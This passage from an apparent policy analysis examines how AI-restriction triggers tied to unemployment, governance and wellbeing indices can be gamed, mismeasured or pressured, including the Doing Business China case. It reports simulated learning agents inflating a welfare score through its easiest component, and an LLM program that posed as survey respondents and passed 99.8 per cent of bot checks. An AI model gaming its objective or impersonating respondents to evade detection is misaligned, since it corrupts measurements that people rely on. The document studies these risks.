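The model also gives a reason to attach weaker consequences to noisier measures. A bonus that depends partly on luck is worth less to a cautious worker, so the employer has to pay more overall to offer it. In the simplest case there is one task, effort t brings a benefit of t and costs the worker t²/2, and the best bonus rate is

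1/(1 + rσ²),

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If rσ² is 1, the worker should receive half the value of each extra unit of output. If it is 4, the worker should receive a fifth. A poor country that plans its health budget around aid is in a similar position if a random error in an index could take the aid away.

Still, a country differs from a single worker because its ministries, regions and companies want different things. A fixed wage also works well only for people who do reasonable work without a bonus. Many teachers do, but a company that profits from replacing staff has little reason to slow down unprompted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other suggestion, which may be more useful here, is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a strong incentive for one kind of work does not draw effort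 away from the other. In the example, the safety inspectors would belong to a separate agency whose staff and budget did not depend on the index.

### Who manipulates under a cliff and under a graduated schedule

A government willing to manipulate its score still has to decide whether the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a fund gives a prize worth B to every country that scores at least 60. A country whose true score is g points below 60 can add m points, by gaming or falsification, at a cost of cm²/2. The number c is larger where manipulation is harder or riskier. Squaring m makes each extra point cost more than the last, which is realistic if governments use the easiest tricks first and large lies are easier to detect.

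Under this cliff, adding fewer than g points earns nothing and adding more is a waste. The country therefore cheats if the cost of adding exactly g points is no more than the prize:

cg²/2 ≤ B, which means g ≤ √(2B/c).

With B = 9 and c = 2, the limit is √9, or 3 points. A country one point short gives up 1 to gain 9, a country two points short gives up 4, and a country three points short gives up 9 and breaks even. Countries more than 3 points short report honestly. Every country within 3 points cheats by reporting exactly 60, which leaves a gap in the scores just below 60. Economists call such a pile-up bunching and look for it in real data.

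A prize four times as large would double the range to 6 points. With the original prize, the fund could respond by raising the threshold to 63, which only countries with a true score of 60 or more would find worth reaching. The money would go to the right countries, but a country with a true score of 61 would have to cheat to receive what it deserved. A restriction trigger similarly tempts a government to cheat when its unemployment rate is slightly above the threshold.

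Now suppose the fund uses a graduated schedule instead, in which each point is worth b. Adding m points brings in bm and costs cm²/2, so a government keeps adding until a further small increase would cost as much as it earned. This happens at

m = b/c.

The true score does not appear in the formula, so countries with the same c all add the same amount and keep their order, apart from complications near the ends of the schedule. For example, if the fund spread the prize of 9 evenly over the ten points from 50 to 60, each point would be worth 0.9 and each country would add 0.45 points. A fund that knew b and c could subtract 0.45 from every score to recover the true scores.

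The schedule thus tempts more governments, but each of them manipulates much less. That is not clearly an improvement if even slight manipulation teaches a statistical office to take orders. However, in the formula a very small manipulation costs almost nothing, and under this schedule a government gains only about 0.2 from manipulating, after costs. An additional fixed cost above 0.2, such as the risk of a scandal, would deter every government. The same fixed cost would hardly reduce the incentive under the cliff, where a country one point short gains 8 by cheating. This is a strong argument for schedules in countries where the press and the courts can still embarrass a government.

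Manipulation leaves the order of the countries unchanged only if it is equally difficult for all of them. In the earlier example of two imaginary countries, suppose Arden's government controls its statistical office, while Belmar has an independent office and a free press.

| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 55 | 56 |
| Cost of manipulation, c | 0.5 | 2 |
| Furthest it would go to reach a cliff | 6 points | 3 points |
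| Reported score with a cliff at 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Payment under the cliff | 9 | 0 |
| Points added under the schedule | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Reported score under the schedule | 56.8 | 56.45 |
| Payment under the schedule | 6.1 | 5.8 |

Arden comes out ahead under both rules, although Belmar's true score is higher. The cliff does much more damage, because it gives Arden the whole prize when honest reports would have earned neither country anything. With honest reports, the schedule would have paid Arden 4.5 and Belmar 5.4, so manipulation still reverses the order but leaves the payments close together. The fund cannot fix this by subtracting the same number from every score. It would have to know how easily each government can manipulate its score, and governments have strong reason to hide that. The problem is probably worst for governance indices, since a country whose government can easily falsify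 its figures is likely to be badly governed in other ways too.

### Why a weaker response can be more accurate

A decision-maker who knows that some countries manipulate more than others, but not which ones, can still choose how strongly to react to the scores. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out the best choice. Each agent in their model has a natural value η, which the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability γ, which is only a nuisance. The agent reports

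x = η + mβγ,

where β is the strength of the decision-maker's response and m is now a measure of how easy the data are to manipulate in general. This is the graduated schedule again, with β in place of b and mγ in place of 1/c. The decision-maker wants an allocation, βx plus a constant, that is as close as possible to η.

In their numerical example, m is 1, and natural value and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. A naive decision-maker studies data from before anything depended on the reports, finds that they match natural values perfectly, and sets β at 1. The agents then start to manipulate their reports. If the decision-maker keeps re-estimating the relationship and adjusting the rule, β can settle at about 0.68, where the rule fits the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that it's better to commit to a weaker response, about 0.59 in this example.

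If a rule already fits its data, changing β slightly reduces its accuracy very little. But a slightly weaker response noticeably reduces manipulation, so the reports become more informative.

Under their loss formula, the naive rule has an average squared error of 1, even after a correction for the average amount of manipulation. Ignoring the reports completely would give the same error. The error falls to about 0.317 at a β of 0.68. Committing to the weaker response, a β of 0.59, lowers it to 0.289, a further reduction of only about 9 per cent, so most of the improvement here comes from taking manipulation into account at all. The gain from commitment can be far larger if agents with low natural values are the best at gaming, as seems likely for governance scores. In the extreme case that Frankel and Kartik describe, the repeatedly adjusted rule does hardly better than ignoring the data,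 while the committed rule is almost perfect.

The commitment is hard to keep because, once the decision-maker has set β at 0.59 and received the reports, a β of 0.74 would make the best use of them. A minister with discretion will be tempted to react more strongly each year, and governments that expect this will manipulate more. The model therefore supports writing an automatic response into law, as long as that response is gentle.

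Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, so their result does not directly show how to improve a rule with a cliff. They also assume that the decision-maker cares about accuracy and gains nothing when agents raise their scores. An aid agency that hopes countries will reform to qualify has a different aim, and they note that a stronger response may then be better. For an index with several components, they suggest weakening the response most for the components that are easiest to manipulate.

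### Forecasts that already include the policy

Official statistics describe the past, so a government that wants to act early might prefer to use a forecast. Suppose a rule pauses some AI deployment whenever the published forecast of next year's unemployment is at least 10 per cent. Forecasters know that unemployment will be 12 per cent without the pause and 8 per cent with it. No forecast they publish can be right, because any forecast of 10 per cent or more starts the pause and leads to 8 per cent unemployment, while any lower forecast leads to 12 per cent.

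Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found a related problem in proposals for central banks to target private forecasts of inflation. If everybody trusts the bank to keep inflation at 2 per cent, forecasters will predict 2 per cent whatever is happening in the economy. The bank then cannot learn from the forecasts what it must do to keep inflation there. The paper showed that strict targeting of forecasts is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which people make the best use of what they know, including how policy will respond. It concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy.

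A graduated response makes a correct forecast possible again, but the forecast becomes less informative as the policy becomes stronger. Let u be what unemployment would be without the policy, and suppose the policy reduces it by a points for every point by which the forecast f exceeds 6 per cent. A correct forecast has to satisfy

f = u − a(f − 6), so f = (u + 6a)/(1 + a).

If a is 0.5, the forecast is 10 per cent when u is 12 and 12 per cent when u is 15. If a is 5, the forecasts are 7 and 7.5 per cent, so a three-point difference in the underlying problem changes the forecast by only half a point, which ordinary forecasting errors could easily hide.

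Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, argue that market prices can become less informative when a central bank takes them into account in its guidance about future policy, because traders then put less weight on their own private information. A betting market on AI job losses might also become less informative if a policy trigger depended on it.

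The US Federal Reserve's record fits this concern. Its policy committee uses staff forecasts of inflation, which *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) compared with inflation a year later. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and again in the late 1990s, a forecast one percentage point higher went with inflation about one point higher. The relationship turned negative in the mid-2000s and was then close to zero until the data ended in 2016.

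In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, forecasters who are unsure how strongly policymakers will react do best to tone down their forecasts, because a bold forecast provokes a larger and less predictable reaction. The Fed's record therefore doesn't mean that its staff became worse at their jobs, though Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu accept that other forces also affected it. In the model, this bias towards muted forecasts shrinks as the reaction becomes more predictable, which favours automatic rules over rules that a minister can suspend.

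Most of the American proposals avoid the worst of this problem by using published unemployment figures, though this means they would take effect later. Some of the problem remains because companies can make forecasts too. A company that expects limits on automation when unemployment reaches 10 per cent has a reason to replace its staff while the rate is still 9 per cent.

### A simulated economy that maximises a welfare index

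No bill ties AI limits to a wellbeing index, but Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes something close to it. The paper defines a national score as

Human Utility Factor = Agency × Wellbeing × Economic Stability.

Agency depends on how many people have access to work, whether pay reaches a living wage, and how much of the time freed by automation goes to family life and rest. Wellbeing compares weekly hours of family time and rest with starting points of 7 and 8 hours. Economic Stability is income per head adjusted for inequality and employment.

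Kandasamy wants regulators to enforce three limits based on the score: a ceiling on the weekly hours of work that automation affects, a minimum level of redistribution, and a minimum level of employment coverage. In the formulas, redistribution is the share of freed hours that goes to family and rest, although the paper also describes it as retraining and income support. A country below the minimum might have to pause or review further automation. Kandasamy also suggests an annex to the EU's AI Act that would require closer oversight when a company's plans would push the national score below a threshold.

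To test the score, Kandasamy simulated an economy in which a government, an industry and a population make decisions every quarter. In one set of runs, the agents followed the paper's own formula for the best level of automation and, as expected, ended up close to it. In another, they learned by trial and error over 330 rounds of training, with the score as their only reward.

In the setting based on the United States, the intended optimum is no automation, with a score of 0.895. But the learning agents mostly automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour week and scored 1.4 to 1.7. Wellbeing rose from 1 to between 2.0 and 2.4, while Agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75. Kandasamy interprets this as an economy in which people have more free time but too little income to make much use of it.

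Multiplying the components, which was meant to prevent such trade-offs, does so only when a component is zero, because the total is then zero too. Above zero, a gain in one component can still offset a loss in another. If Agency falls by 30 per cent, a 43 per cent rise in Wellbeing restores the score. Wellbeing starts so low that 15 more hours a week of family time and rest will double it. The agents raised Wellbeing because it was the easiest component to improve.

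Kandasamy proposes enforcing a minimum level of redistribution separately, whatever the total score. A separate minimum is sensible, but this one might not have stopped the learning agents. By the paper's formula, Wellbeing can reach 2.0 only if redistribution is at least 0.37, even with all 40 hours automated. That is nearly four times the 0.10 that the American setting starts with, so it is doubtful that the agents found what the paper calls a "low-redistribution" outcome. The comparison with 0.895 is also unfair, because that figure assumes redistribution of 0.10. A minimum for wages would address Kandasamy's concern more directly, though the harm may not have occurred. The paper treats an Agency score below 1 as proof that wages have fallen below the living wage, but Agency is already 0.95 before any automation.

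The minimum is hard to pin down, so a company could reasonably ask a court which value it had to meet. The paper puts the minimum at about 0.42 for the American setting, but its formula gives about 0.24 with the parameters listed for its main results. The formula also leaves out Wellbeing, on the grounds that Wellbeing equals 1 when there is no automation. But the minimum depends on how fast Wellbeing rises as automation begins, and including this lowers it to about 0.20.

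Kandasamy also acknowledges that the main analysis holds its economic parameters fixed, that the simulation caps redistribution at 0.55, and that the model barely covers what happens if consumers stop spending and leaves out AI tools that make workers more productive without replacing them. Because the same researcher designed both the index and the simulation, the result shows that a welfare score can go up while one of its components gets much worse, but not how likely this is in a real economy. The simulation also favors the index in one respect, because its agents cannot falsify figures or put pressure on statisticians, so the score always reflects the true state of the simulated economy.

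## How accurately indices can tell that a threshold has been crossed

Unlike the government in Kandasamy's simulation, a real government has only an estimate of the true score, which may be wrong or out of date even when nobody has tampered with it. How often a trigger would give the wrong result depends on the size of the errors and how close the country is to the threshold.

### What a margin of error does to a threshold

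Suppose a trigger acts when a country scores below 50 on an index with a standard error of 2, meaning that the random error in a score is typically about 2 points. A country with a true score of 51 should not set off the trigger. But if the errors are normally distributed, its published score will fall below 50 about 31 per cent of the time, because 51 is only half a standard error above the threshold.

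One remedy is to act only if the scores for two consecutive years are both below 50. If the errors in the two scores are independent, this reduces the chance of a false alarm from 31 per cent to about 10 per cent. However, it also reduces the chance of detecting a country with a true score of 48 from about 84 per cent to 71 per cent, and delays detection by a year.

| | False alarm, true score 51 | Correct alarm, true score 48 |
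|---|---|---|
| One reading | 31% | 84% |
| Two readings, independent errors | 10% | 71% |
| Two readings, errors correlated at 0.8 | 22% | 78% |
| Two readings, the same error twice | 31% | 84% |

The last two rows are probably more realistic for an annual index. An expert who judges a country's courts too harshly this year will probably do so again next year, so the second reading will largely contain the same error. If the errors in the two readings have a correlation of 0.8, waiting a year only reduces false alarms from 31 to 22 per cent.

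An annual trigger also has a new chance to go wrong every year. If the errors were independent from year to year, a country whose true score stayed at 51 for ten years would have a 97 per cent chance of scoring below 50 at least once, and a 52 per cent chance of doing so two years in a row. If the errors persisted, fewer countries would ever be wrongly scored below 50, but those that were could stay there for years.

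False alarms can also outnumber real ones. If 100 countries had a true score of 51 and ten had a true score of 48, a single reading would flag about 31 of the first group and eight of the second, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. Lowering the threshold to 47 would almost eliminate false alarms among the countries at 51, but the trigger would catch only about three of the ten at 48.

### How precise the published scores are

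The World Bank publishes a 90 per cent confidence interval with every one of its governance scores, which makes them easier to check than most. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a typical score draws on about nine sources, and a score from one source has a margin of error about twice as large as a score from five. In the Bank's statistical model, the standard error is

1/√(1 + nq),

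where n is the number of sources and q is the precision of each, if all are equally precise. The Bank's comparison implies that q is 3. Nine sources then give a standard error of 1/√28, or 0.19, and a 90 per cent interval of about 0.31 on either side. Since most countries score between −2.5 and 2.5, the interval covers about an eighth of that range. The standard error of 2 on a 100-point scale in the example is therefore probably slightly optimistic for these indicators.

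The indicators are precise enough to tell many countries apart. In 2024, more than 60 per cent of country pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap. But most triggers would have to detect a change within one country, which is much harder. Kaufmann and Kraay's 2024 methodology paper, which describes the indicators before their latest revision, found non-overlapping intervals for only 0.2 per cent of one-year changes, 3 per cent of five-year changes, 7 per cent of ten-year changes and 13 per cent of changes over the full 27 years.

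These figures make the indicators look worse than they are. Two 90 per cent intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 3.3 standard errors, while an ordinary test at the same confidence level requires about 2.3. Persistent errors also partly cancel when analysts compare a country with its own past, so they may affect a trigger based on changes less than one based on levels. But even with narrower 68 per cent intervals, only a third of the 27-year changes were large enough for the intervals not to overlap. A trigger that required clear statistical evidence would hardly ever activate within a single government's term.

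Expert-coded indices have a different source of error, disagreement among the experts. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng 2024) reports that the standard deviation of V-Dem experts' answers to the same question is usually 20 to 25 per cent of the scale, or 0.8 to 1 point on a scale from 0 to 4. A simple average of five independent ratings would have a standard error of about 10 per cent of the scale. V-Dem's full indices should have smaller errors, because they combine dozens of questions and the statistical model adjusts for harsh and lenient experts. V-Dem also publishes an uncertainty range around each score, which a rule with a threshold of 0.5 could use to avoid treating 0.49 and 0.51 as different conditions.

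The World Happiness Report has less random error. If answers on its ladder have a standard deviation of 2, a sample of 1,000 people gives a standard error of about 0.06, and pooling three years of samples reduces it to about 0.04. The true errors are somewhat larger because of how pollsters select and weight their samples. Pooling helps to rank countries with similar scores, but it would delay a trigger. If a country's annual average fell from 6.0 to 5.4 and stayed there, its three-year average would cross a threshold of 5.5 only in the third year. The annual average would show the fall in the first year, and random error alone would be unlikely to produce a fall that large.

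The national unemployment rate is even more precise. The American household survey covers about 60,000 households a month, and a monthly change in the rate of more than about 0.2 percentage points is usually larger than chance would produce. Figures for a small state or a single occupation come from far fewer people, so they are much noisier. A trigger aimed at places or jobs that AI has hit hard would therefore need a bigger survey than a national trigger.

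### Late, repeated and revised figures

Even a precise score can be out of date. The United States normally publishes its unemployment rate about a week after the month ends. V-Dem is quick for an annual index. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies, with U.S. Decline "Unprecedented"* (2026) announced V-Dem's findings for 2025 on 17 March 2026. The World Bank released its governance scores for 2024 on 15 December 2025. It usually updates them in October, so just before an update the newest scores describe a year that ended almost 22 months earlier.

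Some of the data are even older. Several of the World Bank's sources appear only every two or three years, and the Bank repeats their last value until a new one arrives. Jiang and colleagues defend this by arguing that perceptions of governance change slowly and that leaving the gaps empty would raise the standard errors by 3 to 8 per cent, depending on the dimension. This is reasonable for research, but a trigger that requires two bad years in a row would count some of the first year's evidence twice. The Corruption Perceptions Index, which also uses some older sources, has the same problem.

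Several sources can also share the same errors. If one rating firm copied another, the World Bank's model would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give both more weight. Kaufmann and Kraay checked for this by comparing four commercial providers with two surveys of business managers. For five of the six dimensions, the providers agreed with one another no more than with the managers, and their agreement did not grow over time. This is mildly reassuring, but experts and managers may all have read the same newspapers. As Kaufmann and Kraay say, the comparison cannot prove that the errors are independent.

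Publishers also change scores after releasing them. In its 2025 revision, the World Bank removed three sources, added three others, dropped 27 political indicators and let the world average change over time. When Jiang and colleagues compared the old and new scores for 2023, the changes in sources and questions explained most of the difference in five of the six dimensions.

The Bank's paper tested the new scores by weighting every source equally, and the result correlated with the official scores at 0.97 or more. If two sets of scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.97, a country's two scores typically differ by √(2 × 0.03), or about 0.24, which is slightly more than the standard error of a typical score. A defensible change of weights could therefore move a country across a threshold about as easily as random error could.

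Statistical agencies also revise official figures after publishing them. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had 911,000 fewer jobs in March of that year than its monthly figures had shown. Anyone writing a rule based on job growth would have to decide whether a revision could start or cancel payments retroactively. The unemployment rate mostly avoids this problem because it comes from a separate survey, for which the Bureau normally revises only the seasonal adjustment.

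Even that survey can miss a month. The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 after Congress did not agree on funding, and the Bureau could not collect October's household data then or afterwards. October 2025 therefore has no official unemployment rate, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948. Under a rule like the one in the 2025 unemployment bill, nobody could have calculated an ordinary three-month average ending in October, November or December. A law with a trigger needs to specify what happens when data are missing, since otherwise a budget dispute could disable the trigger by accident.

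### Whether experts have become too pessimistic

Adding more experts reduces random errors, but not an error that all the experts share. Political scientists have been arguing about one such error since 2024. Average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House fell during the preceding decade, and many people concluded that democracy was in retreat. Little and Meng looked for the same decline in facts that require little judgement.

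One study found hardly any evidence of democratic decline. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of the vote had, if anything, fallen. Constitutional limits on leaders were stable or slightly stronger, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer killed.

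Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become harsher judges as the news filled with stories about countries such as Hungary. V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always harsh, but it assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time. Alternatively, leaders may have switched to subtler methods that do not show up in counts of elections and term limits. Little and Meng think bias explains at least some of the gap, but they cannot rule out the second explanation, and they accept that Hungary and Venezuela really did become less democratic.

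V-Dem researchers replied that the "objective" facts also involve hidden judgements, such as which candidate represents the ruling party after it splits. The facts can also miss what matters, since a government that controls television can win an honestly counted election. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) accepts that subjective measures have more potential for bias and that objective ones may overlook forms of erosion that are hard to measure. Little and Meng later wrote in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had aimed to provoke a debate about the evidence, not to settle what the global trend is.

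*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, a survey of 334 of V-Dem's experts, about a fifth of those eligible. Of those surveyed, 88 per cent thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country.

To test whether the first belief caused the second, the researchers asked a random half of the experts about global democracy before asking about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), these experts rated their country's recent trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts also rated trends in restaurant quality, and there asking the global question first lowered the ratings from 0.71 to 0.63.

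Marquardt and colleagues take this to mean that experts can keep their professional judgements separate from their general mood. They may be right, but the 95 per cent interval for the effect on democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants remains possible. The experiment also tests only the effect of reminding experts of global trends for a few minutes, so it cannot show whether ten years of alarming news have changed what experts mean by a "free and fair" election.

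The paper's second test used the experts' actual V-Dem ratings. It predicted that experts as pessimistic as those in the survey would lower the ratings that make up V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index by about 3 per cent of the scale between 2012 and 2023, and that equally optimistic experts would raise them by about 4 per cent. The researchers conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most. That is fair for a single country, but the average fall in these experts' ratings was also about 3 per cent of the scale. If pessimism caused the whole association between pessimism and lower ratings, it could account for most of the average decline. Pessimism may well not be the cause, though, since an expert whose own country has deteriorated has good reason to be gloomier about the world.

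Other evidence also suggests that any bias is not large. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, which used surveys of political scientists about American democracy, found that those who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest, though it could not test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly. The dispute is mainly about a small change in a world average. According to V-Dem's latest report, nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, and a bias of a few hundredths could not explain a large fall in any one country's score.

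A shift of a few hundredths can still move a country across a fixed threshold. If experts have become 0.03 stricter, a country that would have scored 0.52 in 2012 now scores 0.49, which puts it below a threshold of 0.5 even though the country hasn't changed. A trigger that compared countries in the same year would largely avoid this problem if experts everywhere had become stricter to the same degree. But it would not detect a decline in democracy that happened everywhere at once.

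### Measuring AI policies and measuring their effects

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assesses how 135 countries govern AI, so it may suit AI policy better than any democracy or wellbeing score. It uses more than 68,000 data points gathered by researchers in those countries. Of the 135 governments, 126 have made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score is about 35 out of 100.

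Much of the gap is between adopting a policy and carrying it out. Where a country had an active law, strategy or other framework on a topic, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases, and in 45 per cent in developing countries. For example, 55 countries have frameworks that cover children's rights in relation to AI, but only 27 show signs of implementing them. An index that only counted frameworks would have given all 55 countries full credit. It would also have rewarded the recent growth in frameworks in developing countries, where 78 per cent of such cases involve no binding rules.

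Even an implemented policy may have no effect. A government can set up an office, give it a budget and publish a plan without helping anyone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit. The index does not assess individual AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. Because the researchers rely on public evidence, a country that carries out its policies quietly may look as if it has done nothing.

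The total score also includes conditions that have little to do with AI policy. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 indicators, including the affordability of phones and other devices and the share of energy from low-carbon sources. These may be sensible in a broad index, but if access to AI chips depended on the total score, a country could move closer to qualifying by increasing its share of low-carbon energy.

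Adams and colleagues found credible evidence in 35 countries that governments were using AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass surveillance. They deduct a penalty for this, but acknowledge that a country responsible for serious violations may still score relatively well overall. A trigger could use the finding of abuse directly, although every decision about what counts as credible evidence would then become a target for lobbying.

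The data stop at 30 September 2025, and the next edition will cover the two years after that. If a country passed an excellent law in October 2025, the index would not reflect it until late 2027 at the earliest.

### Working out how much of a change AI caused

Even a prompt and accurate figure does not show why a condition changed. Unemployment rises when central banks raise interest rates, trade falls or a pandemic closes shops. Trust in government may drop after a scandal, and a party's supporters often lose trust when the other side wins an election. Life satisfaction responds to prices, illness and loneliness. AI could affect all of these, but a national average combines its effects with those of other causes. An economic boom could also hide job losses caused by AI.

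A trigger for income support can reasonably use total unemployment, because people who lose their jobs need an income whatever the cause. A trigger for restricting AI also needs evidence about what caused the job losses, since limiting AI would do little to help in an ordinary recession.

Researchers usually look for that evidence by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with other workers. Suppose unemployment rises from 3 to 6 per cent in the first group and from 4 to 6 per cent in the second. The first group's increase is one percentage point larger, which is a first estimate of AI's effect. That estimate may be too high if the first group's industries had hired too many people beforehand. It may be too low if displaced office workers took jobs in shops and pushed other people out, because AI would then have raised unemployment in both groups.

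Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen took this approach in an August 2025 working paper. Using American payroll records, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. They tried to control for problems at particular companies, but other economists pointed to higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology as possible causes. A study like this can inform a decision, but it is not a monthly statistic that a law can refer to, and a different list of exposed occupations could change the result.

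Lee, Soroushian and colleagues (2025) judged in *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* that evidence of mass job losses directly due to AI was limited at the time. They support better data, including records that follow individual workers for years, which would show whether people who leave jobs exposed to AI find others. They also expect that disruption may become visible when AI adoption coincides with a wider economic shock. If so, a restriction trigger would have to identify AI's share of the disruption when it was hardest to separate from the effects of the shock.

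One possible shortcut is to use the reasons employers give for cutting jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks these reasons for job cuts announced in the United States. For 2025 it counted about 55,000 cuts attributed to AI, out of about 1.2 million. These reports are fast and specific, but they omit vacancies that companies leave unfilled. They also cover only a small share of layoffs and dismissals, since American employers make well over a million in an ordinary month.

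The reasons companies give for layoffs may also be unreliable. A chief executive who has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Another may avoid mentioning AI because customers and staff would be angry. At present, a false answer usually has no consequences for the company. If each AI-related layoff counted towards a tax or a limit on automation, companies would have a reason to call it a reorganisation. New York State added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025. The answers are more useful because an honest one has no automatic consequence.

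AI companies' usage data can show that people are handing a task to AI well before any jobs disappear. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved, and OpenAI has published research on how people use ChatGPT. These data do not show whether the worker then lost their job, did it better or moved on to something else. One company's data are also easy to misread, because its usage falls when customers switch to a rival.

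The companies decide which usage data to release and how to classify it, and outsiders can't inspect private conversations to check. A company that wants to impress investors may emphasise how much work its models do alone. If regulators used the same figures to set limits, the company would gain by describing more of that work as assistance to a human. Independent auditors could compare the published categories with a random sample of records, and total usage with billing data, but they still wouldn't know what happened to the worker.

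### Survey answers written by AI

AI can also corrupt some of the measurements. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that used a language model to answer online surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and set of opinions. It passed 99.8 per cent of the checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents, and cost about five cents per survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

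A wellbeing threshold would be similarly vulnerable if it relied on an online survey. Suppose 1,000 real people rate their lives at an average of 6.0, and somebody adds 50 invented people who all answer 0. The average falls to 5.71, a drop of nearly five times the standard error of 0.06. The published margin of error would not reveal the fraud because it accounts only for chance. A careful fraudster would use less extreme answers, which would be harder to spot.

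The danger is greatest in panels that anyone can join for small payments. Panels that recruit people by post from a list of addresses are harder to fill with invented members, although a real member could still let a chatbot answer. Gallup's global wellbeing survey relies mainly on telephone and face-to-face interviews, and the American household survey also uses interviewers, so Westwood's program could not simply enter either one. Voice models may weaken the protection of telephone interviews. Visits to a random sample of homes are much safer, but they cost more, and a statistical office short of money will be tempted to move its questions online.

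## Cases of pressure on the organisations that publish ratings

A government that dislikes its score can complain to the publisher instead of manipulating the data. Most of what outsiders know about this pressure comes from insiders who spoke up or from leaked documents. These cases prove that an unhappy government can get its score changed, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody has a reason to investigate when the new score is plausible and the government is satisfied.

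### How China kept its place in Doing Business

The best-documented case concerns *Doing Business*, the World Bank's ranking of business regulation. After staff reported suspicious data changes in June 2020, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how they had happened. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former Bank employees.

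In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and the talks would also affect each government's share of the Bank. China was among the countries worried about how the Bank would recalculate the shares. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign had missed its goals.

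From May 2017, senior Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and others that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. Kim replied, as he said he did to every country, that the method might need updating but that China should concentrate on reforms that would count under the existing one. The complaints intensified as publication approached. At a dinner on 14 October, a Chinese official told Georgieva that she was responsible for making sure the report recognised China's reforms.

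The draft ranked China 85th. China's score had improved, but countries with similar scores had improved more. A manager approved this version for printing on 16 October. The next day, Kim's aides asked the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, although Hong Kong had its own entry and ranked 5th. That would have put China 70th. On 18 October Georgieva took over and ruled out this option for political reasons. A manager then suggested using only the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai instead of averaging them, but the same change would have raised some of China's competitors too.

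They settled on a much less visible solution. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking who was advising Georgieva, worked with a few managers to find data points that were open to some "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to other countries' data. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. For example, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts already disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it. The three changes raised China's score by almost one point out of 100, and the published report ranked it 78th, the same as the year before.

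An auditor who looked only at the loan law would probably have found China's new score defensible, but the managers had chosen it for its effect on the ranking. The case also shows why a rank makes a poor trigger. A change of less than one point moved China seven places, and in the draft before that change, its rank had fallen even though its score had risen.

Responsibility is still disputed. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes, but thought his aides had probably acted to get the result they believed he wanted. They concluded that Georgieva and Djankov had pressed for specific changes to China's data. Djankov denied any part in revising the report, but the investigators did not believe him because emails and building access records contradicted his denial.

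Georgieva had become head of the International Monetary Fund by the time the findings came out. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The IMF's executive board discussed the matter at eight meetings. It concluded that the information it had reviewed "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (MercoPress, 2021). Kurtenbach (2021), in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, reported that the board also expressed "full confidence" in her. The board's decision concerned the evidence against her and casts no doubt on the World Bank's own earlier review, which had confirmed that the data were altered.

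Machen and colleagues also state that their report does not imply inappropriate conduct by Chinese or other government officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their countries' rankings. The Chinese officials complained, which any government may do, and the investigators reported no threat or bribe. The Bank's own managers, who knew how much the Bank needed China's goodwill, then pressed staff to improve China's ranking. A rule against improper contact by governments might therefore have made no difference.

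The false rank also stood for more than two and a half years before anyone reported it internally, so a trigger tied to it could have given China a benefit throughout that time. Staff told the investigators they had nowhere in the Bank to turn. Some were on short-term contracts and feared losing their jobs and their right to stay in the United States.

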